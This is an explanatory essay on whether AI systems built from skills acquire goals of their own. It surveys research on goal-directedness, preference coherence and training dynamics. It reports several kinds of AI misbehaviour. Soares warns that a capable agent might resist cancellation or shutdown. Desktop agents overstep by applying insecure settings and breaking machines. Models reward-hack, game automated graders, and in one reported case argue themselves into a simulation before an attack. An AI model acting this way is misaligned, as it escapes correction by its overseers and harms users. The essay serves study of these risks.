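The result for hidden information is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. A robot without a light sensor could achieve the goal of lighting a lamp without ever knowing it. If goals referred only to what the robot observes, the result would fail, because a robot that observed nothing could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. The goals also have no deadlines, which allows the proof to use an agent that wanders at random after its first move. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if speed mattered.

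### Where the theorem stops

The "policy" in the theorem covers everything between the goal and the action, so for a skill library it includes both the library and the controller. The theorem doesn't locate the world model in either part. With successor features, for example, the predictions are stored with the skills. In Voyager, much of the knowledge about what each tool can mine is in GPT-4's weights, while a stored program may record which materials a recipe needs.

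The theorem also doesn't prove that the system uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains the information, but so would a table listing the right action for every goal and history. A system that used such a table would look goal-directed from outside, although it would never compare outcomes when choosing an action.

The theorem also assumes that somebody supplies the goals. Competence at long and varied tasks is therefore evidence of knowledge about consequences, but not of a standing objective.

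### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Measuring goal-directedness by success alone would confuse a weak system with one that isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid this by comparing a model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

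One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with some random error each time. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random picking when it could have gained 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

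The researchers tested each model separately on parts of the task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, build them while some actions went wrong and snippets of Wikipedia appeared as distractions, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

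Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

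These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't describe current models. The method is still useful for skill libraries because it separates having a skill from using it within a larger task. But it only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be following a habit of brief answers learned in training. Other measurements test whether models seek the reward used in training, which is a different goal.

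### Maps inside a model, and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model. The model saw a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Larger mazes and more walls made it less accurate, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

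Some mazes had a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key on one of the routes in 67% of runs. Removing the door resembles the causal test, since it changes what fetching the key achieves. The model mostly adapted, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that this still affected some of its moves.

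The researchers also trained small networks, called *probes*, to read a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The maps were about 70% accurate and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones on these maps. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

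The evidence that the model uses these maps is weaker. Its moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87%. Altering its internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. Other probes predicted the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 25% by chance. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly in at most about 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model seems to hold some information about later moves, but not a detailed plan that the probes could read.

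### Pressing on with impossible tasks

Agents can also pursue a supplied goal too readily. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer and 90 tasks that a sensible assistant would question. In a third of the tasks, the problem appeared only in context, such as a threat in a file the agent was supposed to post online. Another third left out important details, and the rest were contradictory or impossible.

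On average, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of tasks and completed the undesired action in 41.3%. Another language model judged the runs and agreed with human reviewers on about 94% of the labels in a sample. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably caused this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Instructions to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 63.3% to 21.1%, but several other models improved much less.

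Shayegani and colleagues call this "blind goal-directedness", but their examples include two kinds of behaviour. In one example, agents were asked to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. When the graphical tool didn't allow this, some agents tried terminal commands and sometimes left the machine unable to start. One would expect a system that pursues an outcome to change methods after a failure, as these agents did, even though this outcome was impossible.

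Another request asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them. One agent noted that this was insecure and suggested a safer setting, then applied the insecure one anyway. An agent pursuing the stated purpose would have kept the files private. This agent followed the instruction even though it had predicted the result, which is closer to following a rule than to choosing an action for its outcome.

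## The argument that composition only moves the goal to the controller

The tests for goal-directedness apply to one controller at a time. The relocation reply makes a more general claim, that any system which becomes broadly competent by combining skills must have a goal-directed controller. It can be set out in four premises:

1. A skill library does nothing until something selects a skill from it.
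2. New tasks call for selections and orderings that nobody has stored.
3. Getting these right across varied tasks requires choosing skills for their consequences.
4. To choose by consequences is to be goal-directed.

If all four are true, a system that handles new tasks by combining skills contains a goal-directed controller. It might still have no standing objective. The delivery robot whose planner erases each request when the cup arrives fits all four premises, yet it has no goal between requests. To conclude that a system has a standing objective, we need a further premise:

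5. The controller's goals are its own, and they fit together.

A goal is the controller's own if it persists no matter what the current user asks for. Goals fit together if a single ranking of outcomes settles the conflicts between them.

### Skills that start themselves

A skill can include its own starting condition, so that no controller has to choose it. Brooks's robot and Maes's network both worked without a central part that chose what to do next. Suppose the delivery robot's lamp skill starts whenever a room is dark, and its filling skill starts whenever the gripper holds an empty cup under a tap. The code for this would contain no separate controller.

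If the tap is in a dark room, however, both skills start at once, and the robot has only one arm. It needs either a rule for which skill takes priority or starting conditions so narrow that no two are ever met together. Either way, the rule or the conditions select the skill. The first premise is therefore true if "something" can mean an arrangement spread through the whole system, or a person who uses the library as a toolbox. But that makes the premise weak, because a fixed order of priority satisfies it without any evaluation of outcomes.

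### New tasks made of old patterns

Many tasks are new only in their details. Suppose the robot has stored the plan "fetch an object, take it to a room and come back", with blanks for the object and the room. With 20 objects and 30 rooms, the plan covers 600 errands. The robot may never have run most of them, but none requires it to put its skills in a new order. Such patterns can also contain other patterns. Some researchers think language models handle most requests by filling in the blanks in a huge stock of patterns at many levels of generality.

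The second premise is therefore false for a large share of tasks, and that share grows as a system learns more patterns. It is still true of tasks that combine conditions that no pattern covers. The storeroom errand doesn't fit the fetch-and-deliver plan, because the robot has to light the lamp before it brings the water. A version of SkillComposer trained only on synthetic examples likewise chose the wrong set of skills for most real tasks.

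### Copying choices instead of evaluating them

A controller can choose well without evaluating outcomes if it copies someone who did evaluate them. A model trained on records of engineers operating the robot might put the lamp before the water because the engineers always did. A controller could also look up the most similar past errand and repeat it.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains when such shortcuts are likely. Pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb, while pressure to adapt to many situations favours explicit reasoning about means and ends. A trader with the right habits for the bond market will often do better there than one who reasons about every trade, but the same habits would fail in cryptocurrency. Copying is therefore most plausible for narrow jobs, whereas the composition thesis is about broad competence.

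Long tasks are hard to do by copying because so many things can happen along the way. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives the example of a biologist running experiments. If a project has ten experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan made in advance must cover 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of results. A biologist who can think again after each result only has to handle the sequence that occurs.

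The theorem on world models supports only part of the third premise. It shows that a system that succeeds at long and varied enough goals must contain information about the consequences of its actions, but not that the system uses this information to choose what to do.

### The case for a general planner

Some alignment researchers defend a much stronger version of the third premise. They argue that a generally capable system must be able to model any new kind of situation and plan with any such model. People seem to have both abilities. Someone who hears the rules of an unfamiliar board game can work out some tactics before making a move. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, learns whether to eat it by tasting it. A library of skills without a general planner could cover more and more types of problem, but it would fail on a type that nobody had added.

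These researchers compare planning to *Turing completeness*, the ability to run any program given enough memory and time. Even very simple computing systems can have it, but a system that falls just short can't make up for this with more memory. If planning has a similar threshold, a system can plan either in any situation it can model or only in the kinds of situation it already knows. A planner also has to receive a target, because it can't plan without something to plan for. On this view, pursuing goals is part of general capability.

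Critics reply that ordinary computers became Turing complete decades ago, and that researchers have since combined them with planning programs in many ways without a sudden jump to general capability. They think people, animals and AI systems differ by degrees in how well they model new situations. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment, because a system that plays a new game well may have a general planner or may have stored patterns from similar games.

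Even if the planner argument is right, it supports only the first four premises. Its defenders say that a general planner can take any target and doesn't need a fixed one of its own. A robot with such a planner could bring water for one person and turn off the lamp for the next.

### Clean and messy goals

The fourth premise is true by definition if "goal-directed" means choosing actions for their outcomes. But it suggests that a controller either does this or doesn't, and real systems may do it only partly.

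Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system could be goal-directed. In a "clean" system, one part holds the goal and another, with the world model and the ability to reason, pursues it. Changing the goal redirects all of the system's abilities at once. In a "messy" system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations, and it is hard to say where the goals end and the abilities begin. Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle of a spectrum between the two. A person can plan a task they have never done before, but may also take a cookie while walking past the jar without having decided to.

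In a messy system, a new goal can change how well the system performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally strong and intelligent people who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because the animals' suffering would distress and distract him.

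The robot that uses successor features has its goal in a separate list of weights, which is about as clean as a system can be. A language model may be a messier controller, like the one that sometimes pursued useless keys in mazes, so we should expect a controller to respond to some changes in consequences and miss others. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because people are messy too and, as Carlsmith points out, some of them still seek power.

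### Goals that come from customers

Drexler accepts that many AI systems will choose actions by their consequences but denies that their goals must be their own. He describes general capability as a growing collection of services that would eventually include developing new services. The people who order a service decide what it is for. Agents are among the products of this system, but progress doesn't depend on any one of them.

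In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this standard, but its task ends when it arrives. Drexler gave a translation program as an example of a highly capable system that isn't an agent. It might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives than any person has, and use all of it only to translate text.

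Drexler chose military planning as a hard case for this view. AI systems might plan and carry out tactics faster than people can follow. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because it unfolds slowly enough for them to choose and because leaders don't want to give up power. A planning system would offer leaders several good plans with different trade-offs among the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. It would have to predict consequences in great detail, but people would decide which ones mattered most.

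He also doubts that it makes sense to train one system on everything with one reward. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot each have their own measure of success, so he sees them as separate tasks.

In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that language models had changed part of this picture. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single model could now translate, summarize and write code. He took this as evidence that broad knowledge can support narrow roles, but it also weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also noted that the right prompt could make a model with no goals of its own play a character with dangerous ones. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew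 of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than equally capable systems of services.

Drexler has kept the main idea since then. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) attributes people's intuitions about intelligence to their having known only intelligences that came from biological evolution. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) summarizes Drexler's more recent view, which describes an ecology of AI systems where good outcomes depend on the institutions that direct those systems.

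### Whether customers will want agents

Drexler's critics object that coordinating services is itself the work of an agent. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes several of them. One argues that combining modules for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator would have to be very capable. The same critic adds that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent, while powerful ones are harder to make safe. Another critic, Rohin Shah, expects services to come first but a single agent to overtake them at most tasks. In areas such as computer vision, systems trained as a whole have replaced ones that people designed in separate parts.

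Other critics think that customers will prefer agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to advising people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act and learn for themselves. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them.

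Peter McCluskey, an investor who wrote a partly sympathetic review of Drexler's work, considers how much human oversight would slow AI down. If people wanted AI to cure cancer, Drexler would have them divide the problem into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each goal is acceptable. McCluskey guesses that this could delay a cure by hours to months compared with using a single agent.

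McCluskey's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, compares AI systems to companies. As an investor, McCluskey tends to reward companies for maximizing future profits and doesn't try very hard to predict what they will spend on research. This is much looser supervision than Drexler wants for AI services. McCluskey concludes that the burden of oversight will tempt people to make very capable systems more like agents. The analogy is weak evidence that people will put off the risky parts of this change until after the systems exceed human ability.

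Hanson uses companies to argue the other way. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm has good reason to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. By the same reasoning, one AI system should take over many tasks only if doing them together brings a large gain. Hanson also expects systems with a much wider scope to need more internal structure than today's.

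Drexler answers that agents are useful, and that the question is what kind people should build and how far their tasks should extend. An assistant could learn a person's wishes in detail and carry out plans within the law, but it should offer options before doing anything with a large effect. He also grants that someone will eventually build a general agent that improves itself. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he hopes people will have AI services good enough to detect and contain it by then.

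The critics make a good case that a coordinator will be an agent and that people will supervise it less over time, but neither point shows that it will have goals of its own. McCluskey's comparison does suggest how customers could give it a standing objective. If someone tells a system to maximize a company's value, with no end date, the system has a goal it will use to settle conflicts between all its later tasks. Whether Drexler's picture holds therefore depends partly on what people ask these systems to do.

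### Long tasks and wanting

Customers might also get a system with lasting goals without asking for one. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that skill at long tasks and having wants are almost the same thing. Soares uses "wanting" to mean only that a system keeps returning to some target whatever gets in its way. Saying that a blender wants to blend apples would start to make sense if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

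A long task in a complicated world brings many surprises. Suppose the delivery robot has to keep an office supplied with drinking water for a year. The lift may break, a tap may run dry, or a tenant may move the storeroom. If the robot changed its goal after each obstacle, it would rarely finish anything. So, according to Soares, a system that completes such tasks will look from the outside as if it wants something.

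Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the system was trained on or asked to pursue. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, because wanting food, warmth and friends led them to have children who survived. The invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing those things rather than descendants. If training works similarly, the year-long water task could leave the robot with lasting wants that nobody chose.

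In the discussion below Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument uses two meanings of "want". A system might give good advice on how to get X, and adapt that advice as obstacles appear, because someone prompted it to. It would do the same for Y if given a new prompt. In that sense, people control what the system wants. Arguments about AI risk depend on the system having wants that people can't control. Another participant distinguished being able to pursue goals from having a goal. A person can pursue almost any aim for a while without devoting their whole life to it.

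A third participant replied that it depends on the system. A language model that suggests one next step has no lasting aim. But if software repeatedly prompts the model for a next step towards the same target, the software and model together will keep returning to that target. Voyager worked this way, though its designers could still replace the goal by editing the prompt.

The disagreement is about what the robot would do if someone cancelled its task in June. If the goal was only a supplied goal, the robot would stop. If the robot had come to want the water delivered, it would try to get around the cancellation, and Soares warns that a sufficiently capable system would respond this way to an attempt to shut it down. An observer could not tell the two kinds of robot apart from January to May, since both would deliver the water. Success at long tasks is therefore good evidence that a system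 is goal-directed but weak evidence that the goals are its own. A later review posted under Soares's essay adds that a system could also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough to outweigh a long-term goal when the two conflict.

### Two skills and one cup

The fifth premise also requires a controller's goals to fit together, and a skill library may contain skills that conflict. Suppose the delivery robot's tidying skill ranks a cup in the kitchen above a cup in the storeroom, its serving skill ranks them the other way round, and the controller alternates between the two skills. The robot then carries the cup back and forth, using 3% of its battery on each trip.

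| Time | Where the cup is | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Storeroom | 90% |
| After tidying once | Kitchen | 87% |
| After serving once | Storeroom | 84% |
| After ten rounds of both | Storeroom | 30% |

Ten rounds leave the cup where it started and use 60% of the battery. Both skills need power, so the robot is worse off by both rankings. Economists and philosophers call a sequence like this a *money pump*, because an agent pays repeatedly to return to where it began.

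The robot would avoid the loss if it had a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If a cup is worth 5 in the storeroom and 4 in the kitchen, the robot leaves it in the storeroom. The robot could also avoid the loss with a simpler rule, by moving the cup only when both skills rank the new place higher. Either skill can then block a move, so the cup stays in the storeroom.

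A controller with vetoes has *incomplete preferences*, meaning it doesn't rank some of its options. Mandler (2025) explains in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that this can happen when several utility functions all seem reasonable but disagree. Incomplete preferences are different from finding two options equally good. If the robot found the two places equally good, an extra 1% of battery would be enough to make it choose the kitchen, but with vetoes, the serving skill would still veto that choice.

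### A contract between two pizza eaters

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that a committee with vetoes avoids money pumps without having a utility function. Soares persuaded Wentworth that such a committee still misses gains, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

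| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni.

A simplified version of their set-up shows what the pair loses through the vetoes. Suppose that half the time the pair has a mushroom pizza and can exchange it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. Before they know which pizza they will have, they could sign a contract to give up both vetoes.

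| Rule | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Contract | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both are better off.

If the offers are less evenly balanced, the contract has to involve chance. Suppose the pair starts with mushroom 25% of the time and anchovy 75%. David averages 2.5 with vetoes but 2.25 if both give them up completely, so he would refuse. If he gives up his veto with a probability of one in three, the chance of anchovy stays at 75%, but the other 25% becomes pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

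Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a system prefers one option to another but can't rank either against a third, some contract of this kind will improve its results. If no three options are related this way, the system's preferences already fit a utility function. So only systems that maximize a utility function have nothing to gain from a further contract.

A tidying skill can't agree to a contract, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer, evolution or training could make the same change. An engineer who noticed that vetoes were making the robot miss deliveries might decide how many tidy cups are worth one served drink, and apply that rate everywhere. The robot would then have a single ranking, even though nobody had intended to give it one.

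The argument also applies to Drexler's competing services. Wentworth and Lorell became interested in the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximize. Most economists think real markets don't have one. If the argument is right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts, and if nobody can, its assumptions must fail in practice. Wentworth and Lorell say the assumption that John and David expect the same offers could easily fail. They also admit it is odd that the two look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

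### Keeping incomplete preferences without losing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI system that would not resist being shut down. In comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that vetoing offers one at a time isn't the only way to choose with incomplete preferences. Thornley's "Caprice Rule" instead compares whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available one is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one, and allows any of the rest. If the pair can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they should make both trades because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they don't need to decide how anchovy compares with either topping.

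Thornley considers who would have a reason to complete the preferences. An agent that looks ahead can avoid losses by following the rule instead. One that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed a better pizza, so it has no reason to change. The remaining candidate is a designer who looks ahead on the agent's behalf, but a designer who cares about safety might prefer to leave the preferences incomplete.

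Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know which offers will come later. Thornley answered that an uncertain future can be treated as a gamble. If an agent has a 50% chance of being able to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, taking the anchovy is a gamble between the two. An agent that prefers this gamble to mushroom will take it, but one that can't rank the gamble against mushroom makes no mistake by keeping the mushroom.

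Another participant thought that it would still be a mistake, because the gamble might end in something better than mushroom and could never end in something the agent ranks below mushroom. Thornley compared this to choosing a career. Someone who can't decide between accounting and music might be offered a gamble that usually leads to music, but occasionally to the accounting job with one extra dollar of pay. It seems reasonable to remain undecided.

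In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more generally that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule similar to Thornley's and never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycles.

Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually start to behave as if it had a complete ranking. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might pick one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could have chosen either at the start. If options appear that the agent had not foreseen, its earlier choices can settle some later ones, but Petersen proves that some options always remain unranked. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the rule only moves the whole process to the first step,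 when the agent commits to a plan.

Whether the delivery robot loses anything by changing its choice from day to day depends on whether one day's work affects the next. If staff put the cup back on a counter every night, the robot could pick the kitchen or the storeroom at random each morning and keep to that choice until evening. It would behave all day as if it had a ranking, as the commenter says, but it would lose nothing by choosing differently the next day. If the cup instead stays where the robot left it, changing the choice each morning would waste battery again. Thornley's rule would let the robot move the cup once but not move it back, so its earlier choices would begin to restrict its later ones.

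## Does varied training produce a switchboard of specialists or one general strategy?

Training may affect whether a controller's goals are its own and whether they fit together. SkillRL and SAGE use one measure of success to train a controller and fill its library. In a large language model, the skills and whatever selects among them share the same weights. Training on many tasks could turn such a system into a switchboard, with a specialized strategy for each kind of task and a simple mechanism for choosing among them. It could also produce one strategy that works across all the tasks. That strategy might be a standing objective, such as getting a high score on every task, or a habit, such as checking one's work.

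### Options that shrink or merge

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) presents a method for learning options, which are skills with their own policies and stopping rules, together with the controller that picks among them. The designer chooses the number of options but doesn't have to specify useful skills, such as opening doors, in advance. The task's reward trains both the options and the controller.

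Each option's policy learns in the usual way, by making well-rewarded actions more likely. The stopping rule learns from a comparison:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the value of letting the controller choose again. Training makes the option more likely to stop in that state if A is negative and less likely if A is positive.

If a controller always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q, so A is never above zero, and training can shorten options but never lengthen them. Suppose the delivery robot is fetching a cup, and continuing is worth 7.0 while switching to the lamp is worth 7.1. A is −0.1, so the fetching option learns to stop there, even if the difference is only an error in the estimates. Over time, the options can shrink to a single step, and the robot then chooses every action separately, as it would without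 options.

Bacon and colleagues therefore added a small constant to A. With a constant of 0.2, the robot's −0.1 becomes 0.1, so the robot keeps fetching the cup. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) interprets the constant as a *deliberation cost*, a penalty on the controller each time it chooses. A larger penalty produces longer options.

Options can also collapse into one. If one option is slightly better at first, the controller picks it more often, so it gets more practice and may end up doing the whole task while the others go unused. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) counters this by adding a reward for options that behave differently from one another.

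When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal in a four-room grid after 1,000 episodes, the agent with learned options recovered faster than agents without them. But the reward for one task gives no reason to keep the skills separate, because an undivided policy can earn just as much. That reason has to come from the researchers or from a wider range of tasks.

### Composition as a skill of its own

A language model might learn a general way to combine procedures, as well as the procedures themselves. Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in earlier training. One might reverse the string, and another might double every letter. The model, a small version of Llama 3.1, first learned what each function does. The researchers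 then hid the definitions and asked it for the result of applying one function to the output of another.

One copy of the model learned these two-function problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and another learned them by supervised training on correct solutions. The first copy then solved about 30% of problems with three nested functions and about 15% of those with four, although it had never practised either. The second solved fewer than 3% of the three-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't help with nested ones, so the reward had to depend on composition to produce this improvement.

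Practice at composing string functions also improved the model's results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This happened only when the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. A model can therefore learn composition once and use it with skills from another field. This supports the composition thesis, though only for short problems with a single correct answer.

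### From stored tasks to a general method

If training includes only a few tasks, a network can do well by memorizing each one. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied how many tasks a network must be trained on before it learns a general method. Each task has a different hidden rule linking inputs to outputs. The network is given example pairs and has to predict the output for the next input.

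Suppose the rule is to multiply the input by a hidden number w, with some random error, and that every training task had a w of 1 or 3. A new task has a w of 2.4. A network that relies on its stored tasks will soon settle on 3, because 2.4 is closer to 3 than to 1, and more examples will only make it more certain. *Ridge regression*, a general method, estimates w from the examples themselves:

estimate of w = (sum of input × output) / (sum of input² + error variance)

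This version of the formula assumes that w has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across tasks. If every input is 1, every output is 2.4 and the error variance is 0.25, the estimate is 7.2/3.25 = 2.2 after three examples and 28.8/12.25 = 2.35 after twelve.

In the main experiment, the hidden rule had eight numbers instead of one. Networks trained on up to 16,384 tasks relied on memory of the tasks they had seen. Networks trained on 32,768 or more came close to ridge regression, a general method, and could handle new tasks. They used this method even on the training tasks, where relying on memory would have been slightly more accurate.

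Later work shows that other factors matter besides the number of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found that, with an intermediate number of tasks, networks first learned the general method and then drifted towards the specialized one as training continued. In another experiment, researchers kept changing the set of tasks during training. One of them reported that some networks kept replacing their stored tasks with the latest ones, while others learned the general method. Replacement was more likely when the tasks changed more slowly.

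### Specialists behind a router

That description comes from a comment on a 2026 essay, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, about models whose training switches between objectives. For example, companies often alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training. The essay predicts that the outcome depends on how easily the model can identify which kind of training it is in and how much the different kinds have in common.

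| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Much in common | One mechanism that works everywhere | One mechanism that works everywhere |
| Little in common | Specialists behind a thin routing layer | No stable result, as each phase partly overwrites the last |

Suppose the delivery robot must grip cups gently in the kitchen and tools firmly in the workshop. If its camera shows which room it is in, it can keep both grips and switch between them. If it can't tell the rooms apart, each week of training in the workshop will make it worse at gripping cups in the kitchen. A skill like steering, which is the same in both rooms, needs no switch. According to the essay, real systems will probably mix all three patterns, with some nested inside others.

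A commenter questioned why a router would ever form if training first covers only the kitchen, where the gentle grip is always right, and then only the workshop, where the firm grip is always right. The robot is never rewarded for choosing between the grips, so a router would need training that overlaps the two settings or keeps switching between them. The essay's author agreed, and had in mind the alternation between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

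*RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 post, proposes a way for a router to form when training mixes many environments. Suppose one coding environment in ten rewards cheating. Training in that environment strengthens both a general tendency to cheat and a narrower tendency to cheat in similar environments. Training in the other nine weakens the general tendency but leaves much of the narrower one intact. The model can then behave well almost everywhere and still cheat badly in some settings.

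The post offers this as an interpretation of existing findings and reports no new experiments. One of its examples is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5, during a test, reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. The model then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. If training rewards attacks in complex environments and never penalizes them, reaching that conclusion is useful whether or not it is true.

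Specialists make a model harder to test, because a test may activate only one of them. Removing the cues that a router uses to choose a specialist could also backfire. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) points out that current models tend to meet the literal requirements of automated graders with little attention to the task's purpose, and that this habit is partly confined to tasks with such graders. If a model knew less about automated graders, the habit might spread to work that people judge.

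### A race between reward-seeking and local skills

*Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A *local skill*, by contrast, is a way of doing one kind of task without considering the reward. *Physics of RL*, another 2026 post, models training as a race between the two. Three quantities determine the winner:

- The *skill gap* is how much more reward an attempt earns, on average, with reward-seeking than with the local skill.
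- *Learnability* is how fast each strategy improves with practice.
- *Transfer* is how much practice in one environment strengthens a strategy in another.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local skill if it starts ahead and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster. With more environments, transfer also matters, because practice at reward-seeking in one can help in all the others.

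A simplified version of the model shows why. Let p be the share of attempts that use reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning then changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p/(1 − p)), at the rate

[1 + (N − 1)c] × p(1 − p) × skill gap

where N is the number of environments and c is the fraction of each environment's effect that carries over to another. The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is small, because training can't reinforce a strategy that the model hardly ever tries.

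Suppose c is 0.5 and the skill gap is 0.2 for 500 units of training time, after which the local skills have caught up.

| Share of attempts at the start | Share after training in one environment | Environments needed to reach half of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | About 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010% | About 200 |

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, about ten times as many environments will make up for it. The post's fuller model gives the same kind of relationship, a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also studies how a model's starting state affects the outcome and describes the dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

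My simplified calculation assumes that local skills don't transfer at all. If they transferred exactly as well as reward-seeking, practice elsewhere would also close the skill gap sooner, and extra environments would make no difference.

In the post's simulations of environments that differed from one another, reward-seeking still rose with diversity, as long as it earned more on average than the direct skills and transferred at least as well.

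The post calls several of its model's assumptions unrealistic. For example, every attempt falls into one of two types, and improving at a task directly does nothing for reward-seeking on that task. A commenter suggests adding a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill, a trained model would do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. The post proposes testing its model on language models small enough for researchers to measure the skill gap and transfer directly.

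### Tracking traits through training

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes the frequency of a trait. In its simplest form, the *Price equation* is:

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of w and the trait

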